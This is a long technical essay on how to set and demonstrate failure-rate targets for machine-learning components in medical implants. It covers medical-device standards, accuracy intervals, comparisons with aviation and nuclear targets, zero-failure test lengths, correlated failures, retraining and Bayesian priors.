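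The company that wants to sell a device writes the first draft of what counts as safe enough, and the public rarely sees it. There are good reasons not to set one limit for all devices. The same limit could not suit both a thermometer and a defibrillator, and a risk that was acceptable in 1990 may not be acceptable once safer devices exist. Reviewers can challenge a company's policy if it is too lax, and EU law separately requires makers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk.

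The choice of unit can matter as much as the choice of threshold. ISO/TR 24971, a companion report, gives an example scale on which a harm is "improbable" below 1 in a million and "frequent" at 1 in 1,000 or more. Suppose an implant makes one treatment decision a day and causes a serious injury in just under one decision in a million. The harm is improbable per decision, but the implant makes about 3,650 decisions over ten years and injures roughly 1 patient in 275, so the harm is frequent per patient. Two makers of identical devices could file these different ratings, and both would have followed the standard. An assessor should ask for the policy and the unit before looking at the risk matrix.

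IEC 62304 covers how a maker develops and maintains software. Most existing devices follow the 2006 text with its 2015 amendment. The standards committee has spent years on a second edition, whose drafts replace the three safety classes described here with two levels of rigour, so readers may want to check which edition a submission cites.

Under the 2006 text as amended, the maker classifies software by the harm that could follow if it failed. Class A software cannot lead to an unacceptable risk of injury, Class B software could contribute to a minor injury, and Class C software could contribute to a serious injury or death. To choose the class, the maker must assume that the probability of a software failure is 1, but may count protections outside the software, such as a separate hardware circuit, which can lower the class. The class determines how much design work, testing and documentation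 the maker must do.

The assumption sounds severe, and for its purpose it is sensible. The probability of harm is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{software fails}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{software fails}),$$

and the experts who wrote the standard had no agreed method for estimating the first factor. Setting it to 1 stops a maker from arguing its way into a lighter class with an optimistic guess. But nobody believes that the software fails every time, so the 1 is not an estimate, and the maker does not have to replace it with one later. A rhythm classifier that misses 1 fibrillation in 20 and another that misses 1 in 2 million would both be Class C, with the same required process. Following that process probably makes coding errors rarer, though the standard offers no way to calculate by how much.

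The scheme also fits learned components badly because IEC 62304 is about whether software meets its specification. If the specification requires at least 90% sensitivity, a classifier that detects 95% of fibrillations meets it, and the missed 5% are not software failures in that sense. They are still dangerous failures for the patients, and the maker has to deal with them in its risk file under ISO 14971, where it needs a real probability. In 2023 AAMI, an American standards body for medical devices, published advice on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. The advice describes hazards such as biased data and users who trust the output too much, but it doesn't supply a failure rate.

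### Reading an accuracy claim

What regulators usually receive is a claim about accuracy. Suppose a maker tests rhythm software on 400 recordings that contain a dangerous pause, along with many that do not, and the software misses 20 of the 400. Its sensitivity, the share of positive cases it detects, is 380/400, or 95%. A common way to calculate the 95% interval is Wilson's formula,

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

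where $\hat p = 0.95$ is the measured sensitivity, $n = 400$ is the number of positive cases and $z = 1.96$ gives 95% confidence. The result is about 92.4% to 96.7%. The software would pass a target of 92% and fail a target of 93%.

The software misses between 3.3% and 7.6% of pauses, or between 1 in 31 and 1 in 13. With 20 misses on record, the true miss rate on recordings like these cannot plausibly be near 1 in 10,000. If each miss could kill, this is enough to rule out letting the software act without a fallback. It might be perfectly good as a second reader for a cardiologist.

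The claim is much weaker evidence of how often dangerous failures will happen in use. Sensitivity is calculated only from positive cases, so converting it to a per-use failure rate requires knowing how common those cases are. If 1 recording in 100 contains a pause, a 5% miss rate means a miss in 1 of every 2,000 recordings. In a sicker population, where 1 recording in 10 contains a pause, it means a miss in 1 of every 200. Sensitivity also excludes false alarms, which can injure patients too if the device delivers shocks.

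Some of the 400 cases may also be more dangerous than others. For example, 385 of the pauses might have lasted three or four seconds and the other 15 more than ten. If 2 of the 20 misses were among the long pauses, the software detected 13 of 15, and the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate on the most dangerous cases is 62% to 96%. Its overall detection rate would be the same if the 20 misses had included all 15 long pauses. In its draft, the FDA asks for results by subgroup, including by disease variables, but it expects enough cases for a firm statistical conclusion about a subgroup only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that subgroup.

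Some software rejects poor recordings before analysing them, and a maker can leave the rejected cases out of the accuracy figure. The FDA warns in its draft that these may be the difficult cases. In its example, two phone apps for skin disease use the same diagnostic model, but one rejects more poor images and so appears more accurate. The FDA recommends recalculating the results, counting every rejected case as an error. If the rhythm software had rejected 40 further recordings with pauses, its recalculated sensitivity would be 380/440, or 86%.

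Repeated recordings from the same patient also make the estimate less precise, because failures cluster in particular patients. If the 400 recordings came from 80 patients with five each, they would carry less information than one recording from each of 400 patients. With a correlation of 0.5 between recordings from the same patient, they carry about as much information as 133 independent recordings, and the interval widens to roughly 90% to 98%.

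| How the assessor counts | Detected | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the maker reported it | 380 of 400 | 95.0% | 92.4% to 96.7% |
| Five recordings from each of 80 patients | 380 of 400 | 95.0% | 89.9% to 97.6% |
| 40 rejected recordings counted as misses | 380 of 440 | 86.4% | 82.8% to 89.3% |
| Pauses longer than ten seconds only | 13 of 15 | 86.7% | 62.1% to 96.3% |

The labels used to test the device also contain errors. Cardiologists usually decide which recordings contain a pause, and they sometimes disagree, so the FDA draft asks makers to describe the uncertainty in their reference standard. If the experts mislabel 1 recording in 100, the maker cannot demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, however many recordings it adds, because nearly all the apparent errors would come from wrong or disputed labels.

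### How many devices have trials behind them

Accuracy on stored cases is weaker evidence than a trial in which clinicians use the device and researchers track patient outcomes. In an August 2026 review in *PLOS Digital Health*, Abulibdeh and colleagues tried to count such trials for all 1,357 devices they had found on the FDA's list. They collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages, looked up the registry entries and searched for resulting publications. They also ran an automated literature search combining device names with terms such as mortality and readmission.

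Thirty-four devices (2.5%) were linked to registered prospective trials. Twelve had posted results in the registry, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Only 3 devices (0.2%) had been evaluated on patient-centred outcomes, such as death, major illness or quality of life. The main endpoint in 28 of the 34 trials was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials, and 9 trials had fewer than 100 participants. Trials covered 3 of the 1,059 radiology devices and 12 of the 126 cardiovascular devices.

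These numbers show how little evidence the public can inspect, but they are a less reliable measure of how much evidence exists. Makers send the FDA test reports that never become public, so a device with no registered trial may have gone through a careful accuracy study that reviewers examined in detail. The method could also miss trials. Some 510(k) summaries were not available in full, and a search through 510(k) pages seems likely to overlook devices that came through De Novo classification or premarket approval, where clinical studies are more common. But the count of 34 "prospective" trials may also be too high, because the review's table lists 4 of them as retrospective.

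Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that their review has no comparison group of devices without AI. Many ordinary devices also reach the market through 510(k) clearance without an outcome trial, so the lack of trials may be due more to the clearance route than to machine learning. The review also didn't sort the devices by risk class or by how independently they act, although a missing trial matters much more for a device that adjusts treatment by itself than for one that sharpens a scan.

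Some devices are better tested by comparing their output with experts' judgments than by running an outcome trial. Software that measures the volume of a heart chamber is one example, because whether patients live longer depends mostly on how their doctors use the measurement. A trial large enough to detect a difference might also take years, and the maker would have replaced the software by then. The case for outcome trials is much stronger when a device is supposed to change treatment. For example, an accurate sepsis alarm doesn't help patients if it sounds after nurses have noticed the sepsis.

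Even a good outcome trial can easily miss rare failures. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that makers run trials of at least 2,000 patients after clearance, which would be a large improvement on current practice. But if all 2,000 patients used a device that fails dangerously in 1 patient in 10,000, the expected number of failures would be 0.2, and the trial would have about an 82% chance of seeing none. The trial could show that the device helps patients on average but leave its dangerous failure rate almost as uncertain as before.

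## Setting the failure rate that a safety claim needs

Regulators rarely give a maximum failure rate, so an assessor has to derive one by working back from patient injury to the errors of the learned component. The targets used here are illustrations, not regulatory limits.

### From a harm to a target

In a pacemaker, a learned component might decide, beat by beat, whether the heart has beaten by itself. If it mistakes electrical noise for heartbeats, the pacemaker withholds its pulses and the patient may faint or die. The assessor starts by naming the harm, which here is death or serious injury from withheld pacing. The opposite error, a pulse at the wrong moment, can occasionally set off a dangerous rhythm. It needs its own target because a different share of those errors will cause injury. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on machine learning, recommends finding such harms by tracing forward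 from each way a prediction can be wrong and backward from accidents that have happened or could happen.

The next step is to set a tolerable rate for that harm, say 1 in 100,000 patient-years, which would mean about ten deaths or serious injuries a year among a million patients. This rate cannot be calculated. Lundteigen (2026) notes in *Functional Safety* that authorities, companies or society set such criteria, depending on the field, and under ISO 14971 the manufacturer does. The rate should cover only the learned component's share of the risk. If the whole pacemaker may seriously injure 1 patient in 10,000 each year, most of that allowance has to go to the leads, the battery and the rest of the software.

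The assessor then divides by the share of dangerous failures that lead to the harm. Many pacemaker patients have some heart rhythm of their own, which may carry them through a failure. If 1 failure in 10 ends in death or serious injury, the component may fail dangerously once in 10,000 patient-years. The last step converts this rate to the unit in which the maker tests the component. In symbols,

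$$p = \frac{r}{s\,n},$$

where $r$ is the tolerable rate of harm per patient-year, $s$ is the share of dangerous failures that cause the harm, and $n$ is the number of uses per patient-year. A heart beating 70 times a minute beats about 37 million times a year, so the component may make about 2.7 dangerous errors per trillion beat decisions.

The share $s$ is the easiest number to get wrong. For machinery, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2022) treats people's exposure to a hazard and their chance of avoiding harm as separate factors. With pacemakers, both vary greatly between patients. Someone whose heart produces no beats of its own is always exposed and cannot avoid the harm, so $s$ is close to 1. A maker who used the average of 1 in 10 would expose that patient to ten times the tolerable risk. Calculating the target for the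 most dependent patients is safer.

When surgeons are supposed to catch the failures, $s$ is the share they miss. If an assessor tolerates one bile duct injury from wrong labels in 50,000 gallbladder operations, the model can be allowed to fail dangerously in at most 1 operation in 5,000 when surgeons catch nine wrong labels in ten, but in at most 1 in 25,000 when they catch half. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance for makers of large aircraft, says that estimating the probability of crew errors is not currently feasible. Makers who rely on pilots to correct a failure must instead verify that the crew would recognise the warning and could respond in time. A medical assessor could measure surgeons' catch rate in simulated operations, but should assume a lower rate for surgeons who have used the display for a year.

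### The same target in different units

"One in a billion" sounds very safe, but a patient's risk depends on what the billion counts.

| Rate as stated | Per beat decision | Per hour | Per patient-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion beat decisions | 1 in a billion | 4.2 in a million | 0.037, or 1 in 27 |
| 1 in a billion hours | 2.4 in 10 trillion | 1 in a billion | 1 in 114,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 patient-years | 2.7 in 10 trillion | 1.1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 |

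Among 100,000 patients, a rate of one dangerous error per billion beat decisions would produce about 3,700 such errors a year, while a rate of one per 100,000 patient-years would produce one.

Beats are also a poor unit because a single missed beat seldom hurts anyone, while a five-second pause, or about five missed beats in a row, can make a patient faint. A model that misreads one beat because of noise from a damaged lead will probably misread the next one too, so the probability of a long pause could be nearly as high as that of a single error. If errors were independent, a 1 in 1,000 chance of error per beat would make the probability of five consecutive errors only 1 in a million billion. An assessor should therefore define the failure as a pause of a stated length and set the target in pauses per patient-year.

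For an ICD that must recognise ventricular fibrillation, it is natural to measure the failure rate per episode. Suppose that patients have one episode every 20 years on average, and that every missed episode is fatal. To keep deaths from missed episodes to 1 in 100,000 patient-years, the device may miss at most 1 episode in 5,000. This is the same risk as 2.7 errors in 10 trillion beats, but a maker could conceivably collect thousands of recorded episodes. Unnecessary shocks would need a separate target, in patient-years, because the device can deliver one at any time.

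### Targets in other industries

Other industries have used numerical targets for decades. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) lists several. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. Aircraft flight control might require no more than one failure in a billion flight hours, and people have mentioned one in a trillion hours for some railway systems. The reactor's target can be looser because a reactor rarely needs an emergency shutdown, whereas a flight control system works throughout the flight.

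The best-known general scheme is IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2010). It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for functions, such as an emergency stop, that protect people from hazards. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the upper limit for each level. The last column of the table converts the hourly limit for an implant that runs continuously.

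| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Hourly limit per patient-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | below 1 in 10 | below 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 11 |
| SIL 2 | below 1 in 100 | below 1 in 1 million | 1 in 114 |
| SIL 3 | below 1 in 1,000 | below 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,140 |
| SIL 4 | below 1 in 10,000 | below 1 in 100 million | 1 in 11,400 |

On this scale, one dangerous error per billion beats only reaches SIL 1. If every dangerous failure caused harm, the target would be 1 in 100,000 patient-years, which is near the strict end of SIL 4. The standard does not let makers claim a rate below 1 in a billion hours for a single complex system, because the committee considered this the limit of what engineers could achieve.

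Civil aviation's figure of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours was derived much like the one for the pacemaker. The FAA traces it to the British regulators who certified Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of these, so they set a target of one per 10 million flight hours for all systems together. Checking that total was impractical, so they assumed, without counting them, that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the target, one per billion flight hours.

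The FAA allows less severe failures to happen more often. A "hazardous" failure, which could seriously injure or kill a small number of people, may happen up to about once in 10 million flight hours, and a "major" one, which might cause some injuries, up to once in 100,000. The FAA treats these limits as orders of magnitude and may accept a calculated rate three times the limit for the two most severe classes.

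### Why the targets do not transfer to medicine

Exposure time is the simplest obstacle to applying an aviation failure rate to implants. A passenger might fly 20 hours a year, but an implant works for all 8,760. At the same hourly failure rate, the implant patient's annual risk is about 440 times higher.

Pacemaker failures also differ from aircraft failures in severity. A catastrophic failure in aviation normally destroys the aircraft and kills many people, whereas a pacemaker failure kills one person, so it looks more like a hazardous failure by the FAA's definitions. The target for hazardous failures would allow one fatal pacemaker failure in about 1,140 patient-years, and the target for catastrophic failures would allow one in about 114,000. An assessor could defend either target by analogy.

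The aviation number comes with a design rule that, with narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. A learned component that alone decided whether a patient received a lifesaving shock would break this rule, whatever its probability of failure. The FAA warns that meeting the number alone is not enough, and that the numbers are not goals for accident rates.

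These industries do not usually show by testing that their software meets such numbers. Because complex systems cannot be tested exhaustively, the FAA accepts a disciplined development process to minimise design errors. As Ladkin points out, the numbers in IEC 61508 apply to whole safety functions and random failures, and the standard sets none for software alone. It states that systematic failures cannot in general be quantified, but a maker that follows all its requirements may still treat the target as met. This is a reasonable compromise for hand-written code, but a much weaker basis for a numerical claim about a learned component, because engineers cannot check it line by line.

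The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 also excludes medical equipment that complies with IEC 60601, the main series of safety standards for electrical medical devices. A draft of the third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), no longer lists this exclusion and sorts AI software into three classes. The draft covers Class I directly and Class II with extra requirements from another document. For Class III, it applies the safety levels only to the hardware that runs the software. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*), but that edition will not settle which level a particular medical device needs.

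### Absolute limit or net benefit

Patients still have their disease if a regulator withholds a medical device, whereas airline passengers can stay home or take another flight if an unsafe aircraft is grounded. This is the main reason some people reject an absolute limit on device-caused harm and ask instead whether patients do better with the device than with current care. US law leans this way, since it requires the FDA to weigh a device's probable benefit to health against its probable risks. Littlewood likewise describes acceptable risk as a judgment about benefits and costs. The National Academies warn that setting tolerable risk too high harms safety and setting it too low harms innovation.

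Take an invented implant that uses a learned component to detect and treat a dangerous rhythm in patients who currently receive only drugs. It prevents three quarters of the deaths from that rhythm, but it also kills some patients by delivering shocks that they did not need. For 100,000 patients followed for a year, the numbers are:

| | Current care | With the implant |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from the rhythm | 200 | 50 |
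| Deaths caused by the device | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 200 | 55 |

The implant would fail an absolute limit of 1 device-caused death per 100,000 patient-years, because it causes 5. It would easily pass the net-benefit standard, because it saves 145 lives a year. If the regulator delayed approval for three years while the maker reduced the 5 deaths to 1, 435 more people would die. The improvement would save 4 lives a year, so it would take more than a century to offset those deaths. The maker could also have worked on the improvement while selling the device.

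The two standards disagree whenever the number of deaths the device causes lies between the absolute limit and the number it prevents. The implant could also satisfy the absolute limit and still leave patients worse off, for example if it caused 0.8 deaths per 100,000 patient-years and prevented 0.3.

Supporters of an absolute limit have a good reply to the first case. If net benefit were the only test, the implant could kill 149 patients a year and still pass, so its maker would have little reason to fix a fault that killed five. Some of the patients it kills would otherwise have lived for decades on medication. The 150 prevented deaths are also an estimate, which might come from a small trial or from accuracy on stored recordings, so a maker could easily overstate the benefit used to justify the harm.

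These objections are strong reasons to demand better evidence of benefit, but not to withhold a device that clearly saves many more people than it kills. A cautious assessor could compare the upper confidence bound on device-caused deaths with the lower confidence bound on deaths prevented. The maker should also have to remove any harm it can without losing the benefit, as EU law already requires. Under both conditions, a fixed limit is most useful as a warning that a device needs an unusually strong case.

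The comparison also has to use the patients who will receive the device. In people whose yearly risk of death from the rhythm is 4 in 100,000, the same implant would prevent 3 deaths and cause 5. A maker that won approval for high-risk patients and then sold the implant more widely could turn a large benefit into a net harm without changing the software.

For a learned function in a pacemaker, the two disputed standards lead to similar targets. The alternative is usually an ordinary pacemaker, which already paces reliably by a simple rule, so there is little left to gain. If better sensing could prevent at most 2 deaths per 100,000 patient-years, the learned function would have to cause fewer than 2 to be worth having. An assessor who considers only net benefit would then set nearly the same target as one who starts from an absolute limit of 1 in 100,000.

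## How much failure-free testing a failure rate takes

The best result a maker can get from a test is no failures. How low a failure rate that result supports depends on the length of the test, and most of the targets in the previous section would require a very long test.

### The zero-failure bound

Let $p$ be the probability of a dangerous failure in one use. If the uses are independent, a device gets through $n$ of them without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence, the assessor looks for the $n$ at which this probability has dropped to 5%:

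$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3.0 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$. For 99% confidence, $\ln 0.01$ is about −4.6, so the test needs $4.6/p$ uses. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives 4,602 failure-free demands to support a rate of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence.

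For a device that works continuously, the formula uses operating time instead of the number of uses. NASA (2023) applies it to electronic parts by adding up the hours of every part on test. If 231 parts each run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound is about 1.3 failures per 100,000 hours. Patient-years can be added up the same way if the failure rate stays constant.

A failure during the test doesn't rule out the target, but the test then has to be longer. With $k$ failures, the required value of $m = np$ solves

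$$e^{-m}\sum_{j=0}^{k}\frac{m^j}{j!} = 0.05,$$

which gives about 4.7 for one failure and 6.3 for two.

| Target failure rate | No failures, 95% | No failures, 99% | One failure, 95% | Two failures, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 |
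| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 47 million | 63 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million | 470 million | 630 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 4.7 billion | 6.3 billion |

Before the test starts, the maker has to choose how many failures to allow. A maker might plan 3,000 uses to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, see one failure and then extend the test to 4,700 uses. A device with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass this two-stage test about 7.6% of the time, so the maker could no longer claim 95% confidence.

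Good devices also often fail a zero-failure test. A device whose true failure rate is half the target has only a 22% chance of passing, and one whose rate is a tenth of the target still fails about one test in four. Allowing up to two failures in a test of $6.3/p$ uses raises the chances of passing to 39% and 97%, so a maker that can run the longer test will usually prefer it.

### Why testers cannot reach very low rates

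Two papers from 1993 made the standard case against using testing to prove extreme reliability. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered the aviation requirement of a 1 in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about 10 billion hours. Engineers testing a single copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years.

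Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no earlier knowledge should expect after a period $t_0$ without failure. Under their assumptions, the probability of surviving a further time $t$ is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of running another 1,000 without failure is only 50%. A 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing first.

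Medical implants accumulate operating hours quickly because there are so many of them. A million implants reach 10 billion hours in about 14 months. But those hours come from patients who already rely on the device, so they can't justify the original decision to implant it.

Some medical functions also need to act only rarely, which makes them easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure at the aviation rate falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days. The ICD target from the previous section, at most 1 missed episode in 5,000, applies to such a function. At one episode per patient every 20 years, 15,000 episodes would take 300,000 patient-years, but a computer could run a classifier on 15,000 stored episodes in an afternoon. The maker would still need to find 15,000 suitable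 recordings and have experts label them. Butler and Finelli warned that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it.

Neither paper argues that testing is useless at ordinary failure rates. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit for testing, such as 1 in 10,000. The limit depends on the system and the resources available for testing. In 1993 they had remarked that human surgeons fail fairly often, so a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk.

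### Debugging and redundant versions

Engineers had hoped to avoid the long tests by using *reliability growth models*. In this method, they run a program until it fails, fix the fault, run it again, and extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures. Butler and Finelli applied the method to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.00077 after the sixth. If that trend had continued, the program would have met the aviation requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would have taken about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

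Progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fix removes a rarer fault and improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini described a military command system whose estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Learned components probably also have many rare problems, since there are many unusual heart rhythms and kinds of electrical noise, and each may appear in very few patients.

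Another approach is to have three teams each write a version of a program, and to use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli showed that without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be as high as 1 in 100.

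Testing cannot show whether the versions are independent enough. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, which is far more often than independence would predict. Engineers would most likely see no joint failure in 100 years of testing and might conclude that the versions were independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson studied programs with higher failure rates, where joint failures are common enough to count. They tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

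The reason Littlewood and Strigini gave, that some inputs are hard for every system, applies directly to neural networks. Imagine two rhythm classifiers that each fail on 1 in 10,000 ordinary recordings and on 1 in 10 very noisy ones, with noisy recordings making up 1% of the total. Each classifier fails on about 1.1 recordings in 1,000. Both fail on about 1 recording in 10,000, even though their errors are unrelated within each type of recording. That is roughly 80 times the rate of 1.2 in a million expected if their failures were independent overall. Two networks trained on the same recordings, with labels from the same cardiologists, would probably fail together even more often.

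### Trials that are not independent

All the test lengths in the table assume that each use is a separate trial. Decisions about one patient rarely are, since failures cluster in particular patients. A standard correction for $m$ decisions from each patient, with a correlation of $\rho$ between decisions from the same patient, is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

For 1,000 patients with 1,000 decisions each and a correlation of 0.1, this gives

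$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1 + 999 \times 0.1} \approx 9{,}900.$$

If a maker treats a million failure-free decisions as independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in a million. Correcting for dependence between decisions raises it to about 1 in 3,300, which is 100 times as high. The correction formula comes from the statistics of averages and is only a rough guide for very rare failures, but it gives the right order of magnitude for the increase.

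Longer recordings would hardly help this maker, because collecting ten times as many decisions from the same 1,000 patients raises the effective number only from about 9,900 to about 9,990. Testing ten times as many patients, with 1,000 decisions each, raises it to about 99,000. An assessor who reads that a device was "tested on 50 million heartbeats" should therefore ask how many patients were tested.

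The correlation is hard to estimate from a test without failures, because a maker normally estimates it from the way failures cluster. The estimate has to come from other evidence, such as near misses or the failures of an older model, and an assessor would be wise to try several values.

Failure-free tests can eventually lower an assessor's confidence in a system if the assessor suspects that successive tests may be correlated. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) modelled such an assessor, who is 75% confident before testing that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and wants to show that it fails less than once in 10,000. As failure-free results accumulate, the assessor's confidence rises and then falls, because a very long run of successes could also come from a mediocre system whose tests were all easy in the same way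 or whose failures nobody noticed. In some cases, a few isolated failures would leave the assessor more confident than none.

Their result is a good reason to check that the test can detect failures, for example by including recordings on which an older model is known to fail. It doesn't mean that makers should hope for failures, because it depends on deliberately pessimistic assumptions.

### The wrong inputs or an unreliable judge

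The test inputs must also match the operational profile, and Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the match must be exact. They give the example of software with a maintenance mode that starts when a particular combination of inputs arrives. The software may never have failed in normal use because that combination never occurred. A new customer whose equipment occasionally produces the combination will then see failures, even though the new inputs are almost identical to the earlier ones.

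Engineers can look up a maintenance mode in the code, but a learned component may depend on a feature of its training data that nobody chose, such as the faint background hum of one hospital's recorder. Even ordinary software can depend on things its developers don't expect. Ladkin describes a developer who had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured assessors that the program didn't use them. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

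A gap in the test set puts a floor under the failure rate that a maker can claim. If a share $w$ of real use is missing from the test, the model might fail on all of it, so after $n$ failure-free uses the bound is roughly

$$p \le w + \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 1 recording in 1,000 comes from a type of lead that the test did not include, even a billion failure-free tests cannot lower the upper bound on the failure rate below 1 in 1,000. The maker would need separate evidence about that type of lead.

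Someone also has to decide whether each output is right, and Ladkin and Littlewood require that this judge catch every failure. If the judge misses half of the failures at random, the maker can compensate by doubling the length of the test. It is harder to compensate for a judge who makes the same mistakes as the model. For example, if the cardiologists who label a training set mistake fine, low-amplitude fibrillation for noise, the model learns to do the same. If those cardiologists also label the test set, every missed fibrillation of this kind counts as a success, and a longer test only adds more of these false successes.

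In a trial with patients, the patient and the doctor may also miss a failure, such as when a pacemaker fails to deliver a pulse but the heart happens to beat by itself. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, which made doubts about the judge and the test equipment more important.

### What retraining does to earlier evidence

A failure-free run is evidence only about the version of the software that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini argued that, because a fix can introduce a new fault, the only apparent way to trust it fully is to run the new version for a long time without a failure. An engineer can at least see which lines have changed in hand-written code, whereas retraining a neural network can alter millions of internal values at once.

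A manufacturer with 10,000 patients that retrains its model every three months, perhaps under a change control plan, collects 2,500 patient-years of data on each version before replacing it. If a version completes those three months without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 830 patient-years. After ten years, the product line has 100,000 patient-years of use, spread across versions with at most 2,500 each.

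Throwing away the old evidence entirely would be too strict, however. The new version can only fail where the old one succeeded if the two give different outputs, so

$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + d,$$

where $d$ is the share of real inputs on which the outputs differ. The maker can run both versions on recordings from current patients and compare the results without asking an expert to label anything. If the two agree on 300,000 independent recordings, $d$ is below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. If they sometimes disagree, experts need to examine only the disagreements. This seems a much better use of their time than relabelling a whole test set.

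The recordings used in the comparison must not have been part of the retraining data, or the new version will look better than it is. The comparison also works less well for a component that acts on the patient. A pacemaker's pulse changes the heartbeats that follow, so a recording made under the old version cannot show how the heart would have responded to a different pulse.

A device that keeps learning after implantation raises the same problem for each patient. A thousand patients will soon have slightly different models, and a year without failures in one model is only indirect evidence about the others. The maker could avoid this by freezing the model. Otherwise, the maker would have to test the learning procedure itself and count each patient's whole experience as a single trial.

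### Adding other evidence to the tests

The best reply to these arguments is that an assessor usually knows something about the device before testing it. The maker may have used a careful process, proved parts of the software correct or built similar products that worked well. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor uses such evidence to assign a probability to each possible failure rate before the test (the *prior*). The assessor then multiplies each probability by the chance that a device with that failure rate would have produced the test result. If the device fails with probability $p$ on each use, the chance of $n$ failure-free uses is $(1-p)^n$. Rescaling the products so that they add up to 1 gives the updated probabilities.

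A good prior can greatly reduce the testing needed. Bishop and colleagues considered an expert who is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 2,000 demands. Under the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that belief, the expected failure rate before testing is about 1 in 95 demands, because of the 1% chance that the system is much worse. After only 50 failure-free demands, it improves to about 1 in 1,750. Without the prior, those 50 demands would support a rate of only about 1 in 17 at 95% confidence.

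Almost all of that improvement comes from the expert's original belief. The 50 tests only make it unlikely that the system is very bad. Littlewood and Strigini worked through a more extreme case, in which an assessor sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failing and wants even odds that it will run for a million. The assessor must already have a 46% belief that it will last a million hours before the test, so the test contributes very little.

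Some software may have no faults at all, in which case its failure rate is zero for any length of use. Under the pessimistic assumption that any faulty software has a failure rate just above the limit, a method that Salako and Zhao review gives the following numbers for a target of 1 in 100,000 at 95% confidence:

| Prior belief that the software is fault-free | Failure-free uses needed |
|---|---|
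| 10% | 514,000 |
| 50% | 294,000 |
| 75% | 185,000 |
| 90% | 75,000 |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts with a 50% belief still needs almost as many failure-free uses as the 300,000 in the earlier table. The test could be shorter if the assessor had grounds to think that faulty software usually fails often, since a short test would then expose it. But with a pessimistic prior, the assessor must be nearly convinced beforehand to shorten the test much.

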